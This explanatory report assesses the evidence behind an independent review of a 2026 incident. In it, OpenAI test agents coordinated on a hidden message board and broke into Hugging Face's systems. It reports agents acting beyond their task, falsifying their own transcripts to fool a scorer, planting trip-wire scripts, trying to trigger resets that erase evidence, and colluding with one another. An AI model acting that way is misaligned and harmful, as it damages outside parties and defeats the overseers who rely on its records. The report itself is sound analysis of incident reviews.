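# How far to trust AI incident reports based on a limited period and restricted logs

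## What a post-incident review can see

In a post-incident review, the developer or outsiders investigate what an AI system did in an incident and why. The reviewers were not present, so they work from whatever records the systems involved kept and their owners agreed to share.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which AI agents (models that act through tools such as a command line) try to break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and the internet. From July 8 many of them, usually those with unsolvable tasks, began leaving messages for each other inside Artifactory, the internal store from which they installed software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke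 into its production systems between July 11 and July 13. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM, and a few ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI made the connection on July 20. OpenAI then asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for safety risks, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the resulting account published in August, rests almost entirely on records from one week, July 7 to 13.

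### The records an agent leaves

The most informative record is usually the transcript. It contains the instructions for one agent run, the agent's actions and the results returned to it. It also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers, if the developer supplies it. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

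Some behaviour is hard to interpret without the chain of thought. The July agents put great effort into falsifying the logs of their own actions, and their chain of thought suggested that they did so to get past an automated scorer. They had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI ran no such check. A reviewer who had only the commands might reasonably have guessed that the agents were hiding from OpenAI's staff. Even so, a chain of thought may leave out part of what led the model to act.

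Agents also leave data on the machines they use. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, and the reviewers reassembled its 1.2 million relevant entries into messages and files. By matching messages to transcripts, they could follow an idea or an order from one agent to the next, which they could not do with a single transcript.

Network and infrastructure logs record connections, logins, account changes and requests to servers, whatever program made them. They are good evidence that something accessed a machine, and they trigger most alerts, but they don't show why the activity happened. On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, nothing at that point linked the alert to Hugging Face.

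Hugging Face's logs recorded the attack from the victim's side. Its first public notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), drew on more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could use these to reconstruct the intruder's route and list the credentials it had touched, but not to identify the model. Hugging Face's later technical timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covered about 17,600 actions that the company was "able to recover". Part of that material came from logs the agents had left on a hijacked server elsewhere, and Hugging Face could decipher most, but not all, of the encrypted payloads.

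Identifying the attacker required records from both companies. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. Hugging Face, the victim, was at first the better source for the public. At the end of July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page reconstruction with OpenAI's short list.

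Staff interviews supply context that is not in the logs, such as how colleagues assembled a dataset or what a setting was for. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. One mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents treated requests on the board as instructions. Reviewers would need to check this account against training records. It also came from an employee of the company under review, as most interview evidence in this kind of review will.

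### Four limits

A review may be limited in its dates, records, questions or working time. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More time for analysis cannot recover a deleted log, and covering more dates does not help with a question the reviewers agreed not to answer.

The observation window is the span of dates whose records a review examines. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave it as July 7 to July 13. The formal window opened earlier, on June 26, because OpenAI said a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day. It closed on July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. A developer has an ordinary reason to set such limits, since a review has to stop somewhere and the visible harm suggests where. The drawback is that whoever sets them has to decide in advance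 when the incident began and ended.

Both versions of the July dates have some basis because of the second limit, access to records. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, and it says the switch erased every message on the earlier board. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before that date, so they had almost no evidence for eleven days of the observation window.

Records may be missing because nobody can produce them. When an agent's container (its sealed-off working environment) reset to an earlier state, the transcript lost the most recent activity. Wijk and colleagues estimated that this loss covered around 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the board. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct them.

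Other records exist, but reviewers cannot see them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in a later assessment of OpenAI by the evaluation group Apollo Research, information could be withheld for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Security also played a part in July. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the attack, so the reviewers could not question the model or rerun it. User privacy is a stronger reason to withhold records when the system under review serves the public, because its transcripts contain what customers typed. The July agents were working on test tasks, but their records still contained stolen credentials. Hugging Face analysed the attack on its own computers and saw it as a benefit that none of that material left its environment.

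A review's scope is the set of questions it is allowed or has agreed to answer. The July review covered seven questions, including what instructions the agents received, what they did in what order, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the agents used the same board to attack anyone else. The transcripts the reviewers held may well have contained evidence on the last question, so the reviewers' silence about other victims does not show that there were none. A narrow scope can protect trade secrets such as training methods and leave technical questions to other investigators. OpenAI had engaged the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its key findings.

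The time available for analysis also limits what a review can find. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on AI systems to do most of the reading. They ran twelve automated searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour. For several of these searches, including those on large joint projects and on evading security checks, they had no time to read and use much of the resulting analysis, so nobody had properly read some of the evidence they held.

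The three reviewers worked while OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way. OpenAI's staff were busy, and both their understanding of the attack and the reviewers' kept changing. Waiting would have given the reviewers more settled evidence, but the public would have had only the companies' accounts for longer. The reviewers thought early access was worth the drawbacks, and their findings did change as OpenAI supplied more records.

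### Kinds of claim

How much the missing records matter depends on what the reviewers claim. The easiest claim to support is that something happened. For example, one genuine message between two agents shows that they communicated without permission, no matter how many other messages were lost.

A claim about how often something happened needs a definition of what was counted and a total to compare the count with. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents in their transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. Some earlier estimates were around 50 percent, but they used looser criteria and included other ways of tampering with the scorer. Most of the difference probably comes from what the searches counted, and more transcripts would not remove it.

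Claims about the order of events depend on accurate times. The reviewers had no times for individual actions, so they looked for moments when an agent had learned the time from its surroundings and estimated the rest from those. The method mostly worked well in their checks, but it placed one apparent act of tampering before the message board existed, which they think was an error.

It is harder to establish why the agents acted, and the two main accounts of July disagree about it. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that the intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the chains of thought, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence of motive, but Hugging Face's explanation was a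 fair inference from the files the agents went after, and Hugging Face labelled it as an inference.

Investigators have to rely mostly on the victim's records to determine how far the damage went. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with this test and a similar one. OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face production workers (the processes that handle datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. The outside reviewers had agreed not to examine the extent of the compromise.

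Explaining what caused the incident requires more than identifying the agents' motives. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to break into through the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues offer a plausible explanation in which impossible tasks led the agents to look for ways to cheat, and that search led them to the message board. Testing this explanation would require running the same model, HPIM, on solvable tasks to see whether it behaved differently. They could not do this because HPIM was locked away, and its training was outside the scope of their review.

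The last kind of claim is that something did not happen. OpenAI wrote that it "found no evidence" that any of its internal workloads had run a piece of software its agents had doctored. Three days after the attack ended, and before it had finished assessing customer data, Hugging Face used similar words about tampering with its public models. It also said in that notice that it had verified its published packages as clean. This is a stronger claim because it rests on inspecting the packages themselves, not on searching for traces of an intruder. More generally, Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even if the reviewed logs show no bulk extraction, data may still have left by a route those logs did not record.

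Suppose a firm runs 200 agents overnight on its bookkeeping and gives reviewers 190 of the transcripts. One transcript shows an agent opening the payroll file without permission, and none shows an agent sending the file outside the firm. The reviewers can safely conclude that an agent opened the file, whatever the ten missing transcripts contain. They can't tell how many agents did so, because the true number could be anywhere from 1 to 11. They may also have almost no basis for concluding that no agent sent the file out. If the ten transcripts are missing because the firm's software loses the record of any run that crashes, and sending a large file tends to crash a run, then the missing runs are the ones most likely to include an agent sending the file.

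In July, some agents tried to trigger container resets to wipe recent activity from their transcripts. A successful attempt could have erased its own evidence. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged this but still thought success unlikely, because agents on the message board had put great effort into triggering resets and had a long history of failing.

The strength of a claim that something did not happen therefore depends on coverage as well as the number of records. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that the reviewers' records contain. It is 95 percent for the invented firm, if all its runs were equally active. For agent activity on the July message board, the reviewers estimate that it is a little over 90 percent.

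The selection rule is the search or criterion used to choose the records. OpenAI chose most of the July transcripts by searching for the board's address, and that search alone would miss an agent that joined the attack without accessing the board.

Sensitivity is the probability that the review's search method finds an instance that is in the records. It can be well below one even for conspicuous cases. For example, the automated search for falsified actions missed those of the agent that had founded the message board. Later sections use coverage and sensitivity to estimate what a review missed.

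Record integrity means that the records still match what happened, with no deletions, alterations or false entries. In at least 96 of the July transcripts, agents had compromised it in places by falsifying the record of their own commands or the output those commands returned.

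## The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI announced the assessment by METR and Redwood Research on July 29, 2026, nine days after it had linked its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. In an update to its first notice of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the assessment would also inform its technical report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them as a contractor. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, and they valued that use at roughly $400,000.

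### What the reviewers agreed to answer

The agreement of July 29 set seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and were they in internal use, only under test, or never meant for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. In what order did the agents take their key actions?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change during the incident?
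5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate instances of the models collaborate to a significant degree, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions closely resemble those in a plan for such investigations that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh. Wijk and colleagues list three other questions from METR's plan that the agreement left out: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern of incidents, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be addressed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR was publicly urging independent investigations of root causes, and the question about training comes closest to that aim.

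The agreement also excluded from the review the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before the two documents came out together on August 26, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

These exclusions limited what the review could conclude about causes. Under the seventh question, the reviewers could explain how a test full of impossible tasks might push agents towards cheating, but no question covered how OpenAI's training might have done the same. OpenAI says in its technical report that it trained HPIM "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration", both of which look relevant to agents that spent days cheating together. The flawed test is the best-documented cause in the outside review, partly because it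 was the only cause the reviewers were allowed to examine.

OpenAI also set the observation window, June 26 to July 13. It gave the first administrator access to Artifactory as the reason for the start date, which the reviewers had to take on trust because confirming it was out of scope. The end date, when the last meaningful attack took place, has better support. Hugging Face says it cut off the intruders on July 13, and the transcripts show agents discovering that day that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

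Almost all the data dates from July 7 or later, after OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests following an Artifactory outage. The first transcripts start at about 21:00 UTC that day. For June 26 to July 6, the reviewers had OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. The reviewers' short summary of the report, which Wijk and colleagues published a day later, gives July 7 to 13 as the period OpenAI had defined. Those dates describe the evidence more accurately than the formal ones do.

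In the one earlier transcript, from June 26, an agent discovers that others are already using Artifactory as a bulletin board, and it appears to discuss instructions from another agent. Collaboration had therefore begun before the period for which the reviewers had good records. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that the reviewers should have asked to widen the scope at this point and withdrawn if OpenAI refused. Someone replied that root causes were out of scope, which was true but did not answer the objection.

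The objection is strong for the question of how OpenAI's agents first came to collaborate, which the reviewers could not explain. It is weaker for how the July board began, because the reviewers had the transcript of the agent that founded it and could explain its origin. That agent found that it could create folders in Artifactory, noticed other agents using the same store, and worked out that folder names could carry messages. It did not know of a smaller board that other agents had started about five hours earlier.

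The review window ended on July 13, but the reviewers' copy of the board contained entries up to July 19. They noticed that a later group of agents had rediscovered the board and adopted its system of cryptographic signatures, which agents used to prove who had written a message. The reviewers did not investigate further because this happened after the window ended.

### Three visits

The first visit ran from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 80 selected transcripts and a reconstructed set of about 150,000 message-board entries. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 selected transcripts and, late on the last day, the full copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries. The reviewers may have gained less conversation to read than the increase in entries suggests, since more than a million of the 1.2 million entries were fragments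 of files that agents had split up to share.

The reviewers submitted a first draft on August 1. It drew no confident conclusions because they did not know enough about how OpenAI had assembled the records or how complete the records were, and had spent very little time with the larger sets. On August 3 they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data, but offered to go ahead with the data they had if they could describe its limits clearly. OpenAI chose the quicker option, saying it would need substantial additional time to reconstruct everything they had asked for, and invited them back to clear up their questions about the existing records.

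On the second visit, August 5 and 6, the reviewers worked with about 285 transcripts and the full board. They decoded many of the shared files, estimated when individual actions took place, and began matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. By the end, the reviewers better understood how the agents reasoned about ethics and what conventions the agents had developed for communicating, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was.

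The reviewers also learned that OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, the vulnerabilities the agents used, or the message board's address. The board's address alone later matched 1,196 transcripts, so the first search must have covered fewer runs, required several signs at once, or been followed by some further selection. The reviewers did not know which, so they could not tell what kinds of agent the set left out, and a percentage calculated from it might not hold for the agents in general.

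The August 7 draft warned that important events might be missing. A sampling test (explained in the next section) had suggested that the 285 transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and got a similar result. On August 12 it invited the reviewers back to analyse a more complete set of transcripts.

For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI used one simple search that the reviewers could describe in full. It selected every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the board's address followed by "zz", the letters agents used to begin their messages. The search returned 1,074 transcripts from HPIM and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Combined with the earlier set, which partly overlapped, this gave the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts. They sent OpenAI a new draft on August 19, and two more rounds of redactions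 and edits followed before publication.

### What changed with wider access

The largest new finding was that agents had falsified commands and results in their own transcripts. The reviewers learned of this only on the third visit, so they could not have warned readers about it in either of the first two drafts. It also affected how far they could trust the transcripts, which were their main source.

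The reviewers also corrected their misreading of the word "PHASEONE", which appeared often in the agents' messages and reasoning. They had taken it for a stage in one of the large joint projects, but it was part of an agent's name. The founder of the board called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. A later agent with the same task and a much larger budget took a similar name, which the published report gives as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the rest. The founder passed its notes to this successor, which then sent out hundreds of assignments. The reviewers estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

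Learning that PHASEONE was a name rather than a stage changed the reviewers' picture of how the agents were organised. It suggested that one agent was directing much of the work, whereas references to a stage would have suggested that the group had a shared plan with phases. The reviewers had previously been unsure whether the names on the board belonged to consistent agents. With the larger set, they could trace almost any message to its writer and became more confident that a name usually meant one agent.

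The three visits therefore allow a rough comparison of the findings before and after access was widened. On August 3, OpenAI had been willing to publish a report based on the 285 transcripts. If it had done so, the report would have given the wrong meaning for PHASEONE and omitted the falsified results, even with an honest description of its limitations.

The comparison is not a clean one, however, because several other things changed along with the records.

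| | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts available by the end | about 285 | about 285 | about 1,300 |
| Total days on site by the end | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Limit on analysis, in tokens per minute | 40 million | 180 million | 400 million |
| Systematic searches of every transcript | none | 8 | 12 |

By August 15, the reviewers could process ten times as much text per minute as on their first visit. They had also had two weeks to learn the agents' shorthand and find out which questions were worth asking, and OpenAI's staff knew more about the incident.

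The correction of PHASEONE probably depended on the additional transcripts, since Wijk and colleagues connect their confidence about agents' names directly to the more complete set. It is less certain that the discovery of the falsified results did. An earlier search for deception had missed them, and the reviewers came across them while following up that search. They then designed a new search for tampering, which led to the 96 altered transcripts. More careful work on the original 285 might have revealed some of these. Running the new search on the original set alone would have helped to settle the question, but the reviewers do not report doing so.

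For the final report, the reviewers did not repeat some of their earlier analyses on the larger set of transcripts. One of these was their check of whether agents understood that the attack was outside their task. They also never found the transcript of the agent that introduced cryptographic signatures, which they knew by its name on the board, CDA23. The transcript was missing from the original 285, and they had no time to look for it on the third visit.

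The reviewers also had difficulty because they did much of the writing away from OpenAI's premises. One passage concerns an agent whose peers pressed it to sacrifice its own run for an experiment. The agent's reasoning suggests that it agreed, but the reviewers could not tell from the analysis agent's notes whether it went through with the experiment. They added the story after leaving the building and say in a footnote that they are unsure how it ended.

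### The missing model

HPIM powered about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, but OpenAI had cut off access to it before the reviewers arrived. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had shut down all work with HPIM's model family by July 23 and stopped all training and use of HPIM itself on July 25. OpenAI told the reviewers that its own researchers could not use the model either.

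Transcripts record how an agent behaved in the circumstances it encountered. To find out which ones mattered, an investigator would rerun the model, changing one circumstance at a time. For example, the reviewers could have given HPIM the same impossible task without any messages from other agents to see whether it still targeted Hugging Face. That would have helped separate the group's influence from the model's own tendencies. They could also have told the model that nobody would check how it obtained its answer, to see whether it still tried to tamper with its transcript.

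GPT-5.6 Sol was available, and some of the attackers ran on it, but it would have been a poor substitute for HPIM. OpenAI describes the two models as similar in scale but stresses that HPIM was trained to be persistent, so they might well respond differently to an impossible task.

Some commenters in the LessWrong discussion suspected that OpenAI was mainly protecting research secrets. OpenAI also had an obvious safety reason to switch the model off, since agents running on it had just escaped their test environment and broken into another company. That reason is persuasive for the first weeks, but it would be a weaker reason to rule out a later supervised rerun on machines with no outside connection.

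### How well the final records support the findings

The scale of the communication is among the best-supported findings. The figure of about 1,200 agents appears to come from OpenAI's search, which returned 1,196 transcripts containing the board's address. It would therefore include any agents that read messages without posting. The message total comes from the copy of the board. For July 7 to 13, the categories in the reviewers' table add up to about 70,300 messages and 5,200 files. About 3,100 of the messages were automatic log entries, but messages and files together still exceed 70,000 without them. The reviewers also believe they failed to recognise some files and messages, so "more than 70,000" is a cautious figure.

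The order of the main events is also well supported. PHASEONE10841 set up the board at about 23:00 UTC on July 8. Within four hours, agents had worked out how to generate the "flag", the secret string that is supposed to prove a successful break-in, for any task. On the morning of July 10, an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. At about 04:40 on July 11, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal files, and at about 16:00 another agent, JAN183411, ran its own commands on Hugging Face's machines. The reviewers estimated many of the times. A few estimates may be wrong by hours, but in the reviewers' main test, half of the errors were under about 12 seconds. Most of these events are many hours apart, so errors of the usual size would not change their order.

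Some unexplained differences remain between the reviewers' account and OpenAI's. The reviewers write that 38148c found two working credentials. OpenAI's technical report describes what appears to be the same discovery but reports 14. Such discrepancies are easy to miss when two investigators publish on the same day and one has not read the other's report.

The number of attackers, about 700, is less exact. It comes from an automated search in which GPT-5.6 Sol labelled agents that had attacked Hugging Face or clearly aided the attack, for example by looking for exposed credentials. Some may have taken part only briefly. The figure is good evidence that hundreds of agents took part, but it is not a count of agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a narrower definition would produce a smaller number. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours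 before the attack took part in it. This result depends on the same labels, but moderate labelling errors would still leave a majority.

The evidence about which models took part is strong for activity on the board. OpenAI supplied transcripts from HPIM and GPT-5.6 Sol only, so the reviewers could not have found a third model by reading them. But they traced nearly all of a random sample of board messages to agents in those transcripts, so few, if any, of the messages probably came from another model. Their conclusion also agrees with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which names the internal model as the main driver.

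Wijk and colleagues also think that the agents achieved things together that a single agent could not have. The clearest example is what they call a trip-wire. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't learn anything about the scoring that follows. Agents got around this by leaving behind a script that would send details of the scoring process to the board, where others could read them. At least one trip-wire revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The benefit of working together is less certain for other projects. Agents put great effort into replacing the programs they were supposed to attack with easier versions, but the reviewers did not have time to check whether this could have worked.

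The finding on motive is weaker than its prominence suggests. Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) and The Decoder had reported that the agents were after solutions to the test, whereas the reviewers ranked understanding the scorer as the main motive. Their main evidence was an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could assign several motives to each agent, recorded an interest in the scorer for 97 and an interest in task solutions or other agents' transcripts for 89.

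The difference appears only when each agent is assigned one main motive. By that count, about 60 percent were mostly interested in the scorer and about 30 percent in solutions or transcripts. The reviewers had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's transcript to learn how the scorer had treated it. The sample also includes agents that joined after the attack had begun. PHASEONE10841, which prompted the search for credentials, had first wanted access to a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. The records suggest that interest in the scorer was widespread and probably the leading motive, but they do not show that the agents had little interest in answers. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still says that agents expected Hugging Face to host relevant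 solutions.

Many agents wrote in their chain of thought that the attack was outside their task, which is good evidence that they knew it was. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server. The reviewers found one agent that refused to take part and several that held back from particular steps, such as emailing a dataset's owner from a hijacked server to ask for access, but continued with the rest. This evidence comes from checks of 10 to 30 transcripts at a time from the older set of 285, so it supports the claim that such reasoning was common but doesn't give a reliable rate.

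The reviewers' two main negative findings are harder to grade. They found between three and six agents that considered warning a human, none of which tried to do so. They also found that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, as opposed to from automated checks. Both searches covered every transcript, which makes the findings more reliable, but the reviewers could not confirm that the analysis agents had noticed every case. They say that stronger examples of deceiving humans may exist, especially if there were only a few.

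The account is least certain about how the incident ended. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The reviewers think an outside process probably shut them down, but they do not know what it was. They did not examine the ends of those transcripts, some of which were missing. As a result, they did not establish what most of the agents finally submitted, though they can describe in detail how the agents planned to fool the scorer.

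## Estimating what a review missed

On August 7, Wijk and colleagues warned OpenAI that the 285 transcripts they had might be missing important events. A measurement supported this warning. The copy of the message board contained messages from agents whose transcripts they did not have, so they could estimate how much of the activity the transcripts covered by checking how many messages they could match to an author.

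### Tracing messages to their authors

The reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board, excluding file fragments. For each message, an analysis agent (an AI system that reads records for the investigators) searched the transcripts for the agent that had written it. The share of messages with an identifiable author estimates the share of all such messages on the board that came from agents in the transcripts. The sample has to be random because, if the reviewers had picked messages they already understood, they would mostly have picked ones whose authors were in the transcripts.

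In the early test, the reviewers also used the surrounding context to decide which messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Fifteen did, and the search found who wrote three of them. OpenAI later looked more closely and found who wrote six of the 15. It also ran a larger test, starting from 2,000 random messages and keeping about 300 that were very clearly about the attack. It traced 25 percent of those to the 285 transcripts. The true share was probably slightly higher, since the search would have missed some authors, and OpenAI estimated it at roughly 30 percent in its feedback to the reviewers.

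The reviewers repeated the test on the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, again with 100 random messages but this time on any subject. They told the analysis agent to try other approaches whenever its first search failed. It found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and a clear or likely author for six more, which left one message without an author. (The categories in the reviewers' table add up to 101, perhaps because one message sent by an automated script fits two of them.)

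The gap between 93 and 99 comes mostly from incomplete transcripts. Three messages appeared on the board about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after their author's transcript had stopped. Two others came from one agent whose container had reset. The reset also erased the agent's memory, and in its chain of thought the agent mentions seeing its own messages and not remembering sending them.

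The reviewers therefore make two claims about completeness. They believe the agents in their transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts record a little over 90% of it.

### How precise the estimates are

The share found in a random sample can differ from the true share by chance, and a confidence interval indicates how large that difference might be. If investigators repeated the sampling many times, about 95 percent of their 95 percent intervals would contain the true share.

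The most familiar 95 percent interval is the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated results from language-model benchmarks. The same mathematics applies to message tracing, because each question or message is either a success or a failure. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. When every answer was right, the interval had zero width, wrongly implying no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, and consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary.

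For an observed share p in a sample of n, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 99 messages out of 100, this gives 97.2 percent plus or minus 2.6 points. The table applies the same formula to each test.

| Transcripts searched | Messages traced | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 285 | about the attack, reviewers' search | 3 of 15 | 7% to 45% |
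| about 285 | about the attack, OpenAI's closer search | 6 of 15 | 20% to 64% |
| about 285 | about the attack, OpenAI's larger sample | 25% of about 300 | 20% to 30% |
| about 1,300 | any subject, author identified | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to 99.8% |
| about 1,300 | any subject, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% |

The August 7 draft said that the early transcripts held a minority of the attack-related activity. The first result supports this because the upper end of its interval is 45 percent. After OpenAI had found six authors, the upper end rose to 64 percent. The small sample then no longer ruled out a majority, but OpenAI's larger sample settled the question.

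The difference between three authors and six came from the quality of the search, which at first missed at least half of the authors it could have found. The intervals do not account for this difference. Errors of this kind make coverage look lower than it is. Coverage can also look higher than it is, because an analysis agent told to keep trying may settle on the wrong author. The reviewers call most of the six additional authors in the final test "likely". If only the 95 clearest cases count, the interval is 89 to 98 percent.

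The best estimate, 99 percent, fits the phrase "well over 95%", but the sample does not establish that the true share is well over 95 percent. The interval begins at 94.6 percent. If the true share were exactly 95 percent, about one sample in 27 would still contain 99 or more traceable messages. A one-sided calculation, which puts all of the allowed error on the lower end, gives a limit of 95.3 percent, only slightly above 95. The common two-standard-error method would give a lower end of 97 percent and seem to support the phrase, but its upper end would be 101 percent, which is impossible.

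On their third visit, the reviewers could trace virtually any message to its writer, which is some further support, but they give no count. If they had sampled 300 messages and failed to trace three, the lower end would have been about 97 percent. "About 99 percent, and probably at least 95" would describe the existing evidence better. The difference is too small to matter for most of the findings.

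"A little over 90 percent" is a reasonable reading of the result for exact actions, although a figure as low as 86 percent would also fit the sample. The reviewers separately estimated that container resets had erased 3 to 4 percent, which is compatible with that result. Their calculation originally gave 7.5 percent, but they lowered it for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so readers cannot check the adjustment.

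The final test gives a less precise estimate for messages about the attack. In both early samples, around 15 percent of the messages were clearly about Hugging Face, so the final sample probably contained about 15 such messages. Even if the reviewers traced every one, the lower end of the interval for these messages alone would still be about 80 percent.

### The chance of finding nothing

Coverage matters most when a review reports that it found no cases of something. Suppose an incident included m real instances of a behaviour, such as an agent trying to warn a human. Reviewers can notice an instance only if it is in their records, which has probability c, the coverage. Their search must then pick it out, which has probability s, the sensitivity. The chance of both is c × s, so the chance of missing one instance is 1 − c·s. If the instances are independent of one another, the chance of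 missing all of them is

(1 − c·s)^m

If a behaviour occurred three times, a review with a sensitivity of 0.8 and coverage of 0.3, roughly that of the early transcripts, has a 0.76 chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.3) of missing each instance. The chance of missing all three is 0.76³, or about 44 percent. With coverage of 0.9, it falls to 0.28³, or about 2 percent. OpenAI was willing to publish on August 3 on the basis of the 285 transcripts. A report at that point that "we found no cases" could easily have been wrong about a behaviour that occurred three times.

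The sensitivity of 0.8 is an assumption. Nobody measured it for the July searches, which missed some obvious cases, and it probably varies by behaviour. The next table shows how the result changes with sensitivity when there are three real instances.

| Assumed sensitivity | Chance of finding none, coverage 0.3 | Chance of finding none, coverage 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 17% |
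| 0.8 | 44% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 37% | 0.3% |

Good records help little if the search is poor. Reviewers are slightly more likely to miss all three instances with coverage of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3 than with coverage of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.95.

The formula also shows how many instances could plausibly exist when reviewers find none. At a sensitivity of 0.8 and coverage of 0.3, reviewers would have more than a 5 percent chance of missing all of ten instances. If coverage rises to 0.9, the chance of missing them all is above 5 percent for two instances but not for three. Even with the final July transcripts, reviewers therefore can't rule out that a single agent tried to warn someone, since the chance of missing one instance is 28 percent.

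These figures give the chance of finding nothing if the instances exist. The chance that the instances exist, given that reviewers found nothing, also depends on how likely they seemed beforehand. If an investigator initially considers three instances and none equally likely, a search with coverage of 0.3 that finds nothing lowers the probability of three instances from 50 to about 31 percent. With coverage of 0.9, the probability falls to about 2 percent.

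### The rule of three

Investigators may also want to know how common a behaviour could be among agents of the same kind. If each of n independent cases has probability p of showing the behaviour, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This upper limit at 95 percent confidence is known as the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* presents a formula for other confidence levels. At 99 percent, the limit is about 4.6/n.

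Medical researchers use the rule when a trial records no cases of a suspected side effect. The framework *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. It also advises asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. These questions correspond closely to sensitivity, the number of transcripts and the observation window in an AI incident review.

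In July, none of the agents in about 1,300 transcripts appeared to try to warn a human. If the search missed no cases, the upper limit on the share of such agents that try to do so is 3/1,300, or about 0.23 percent. If the search had a sensitivity of 0.8, the effective sample would be only 80 percent as large, and the limit would rise to about 0.29 percent.

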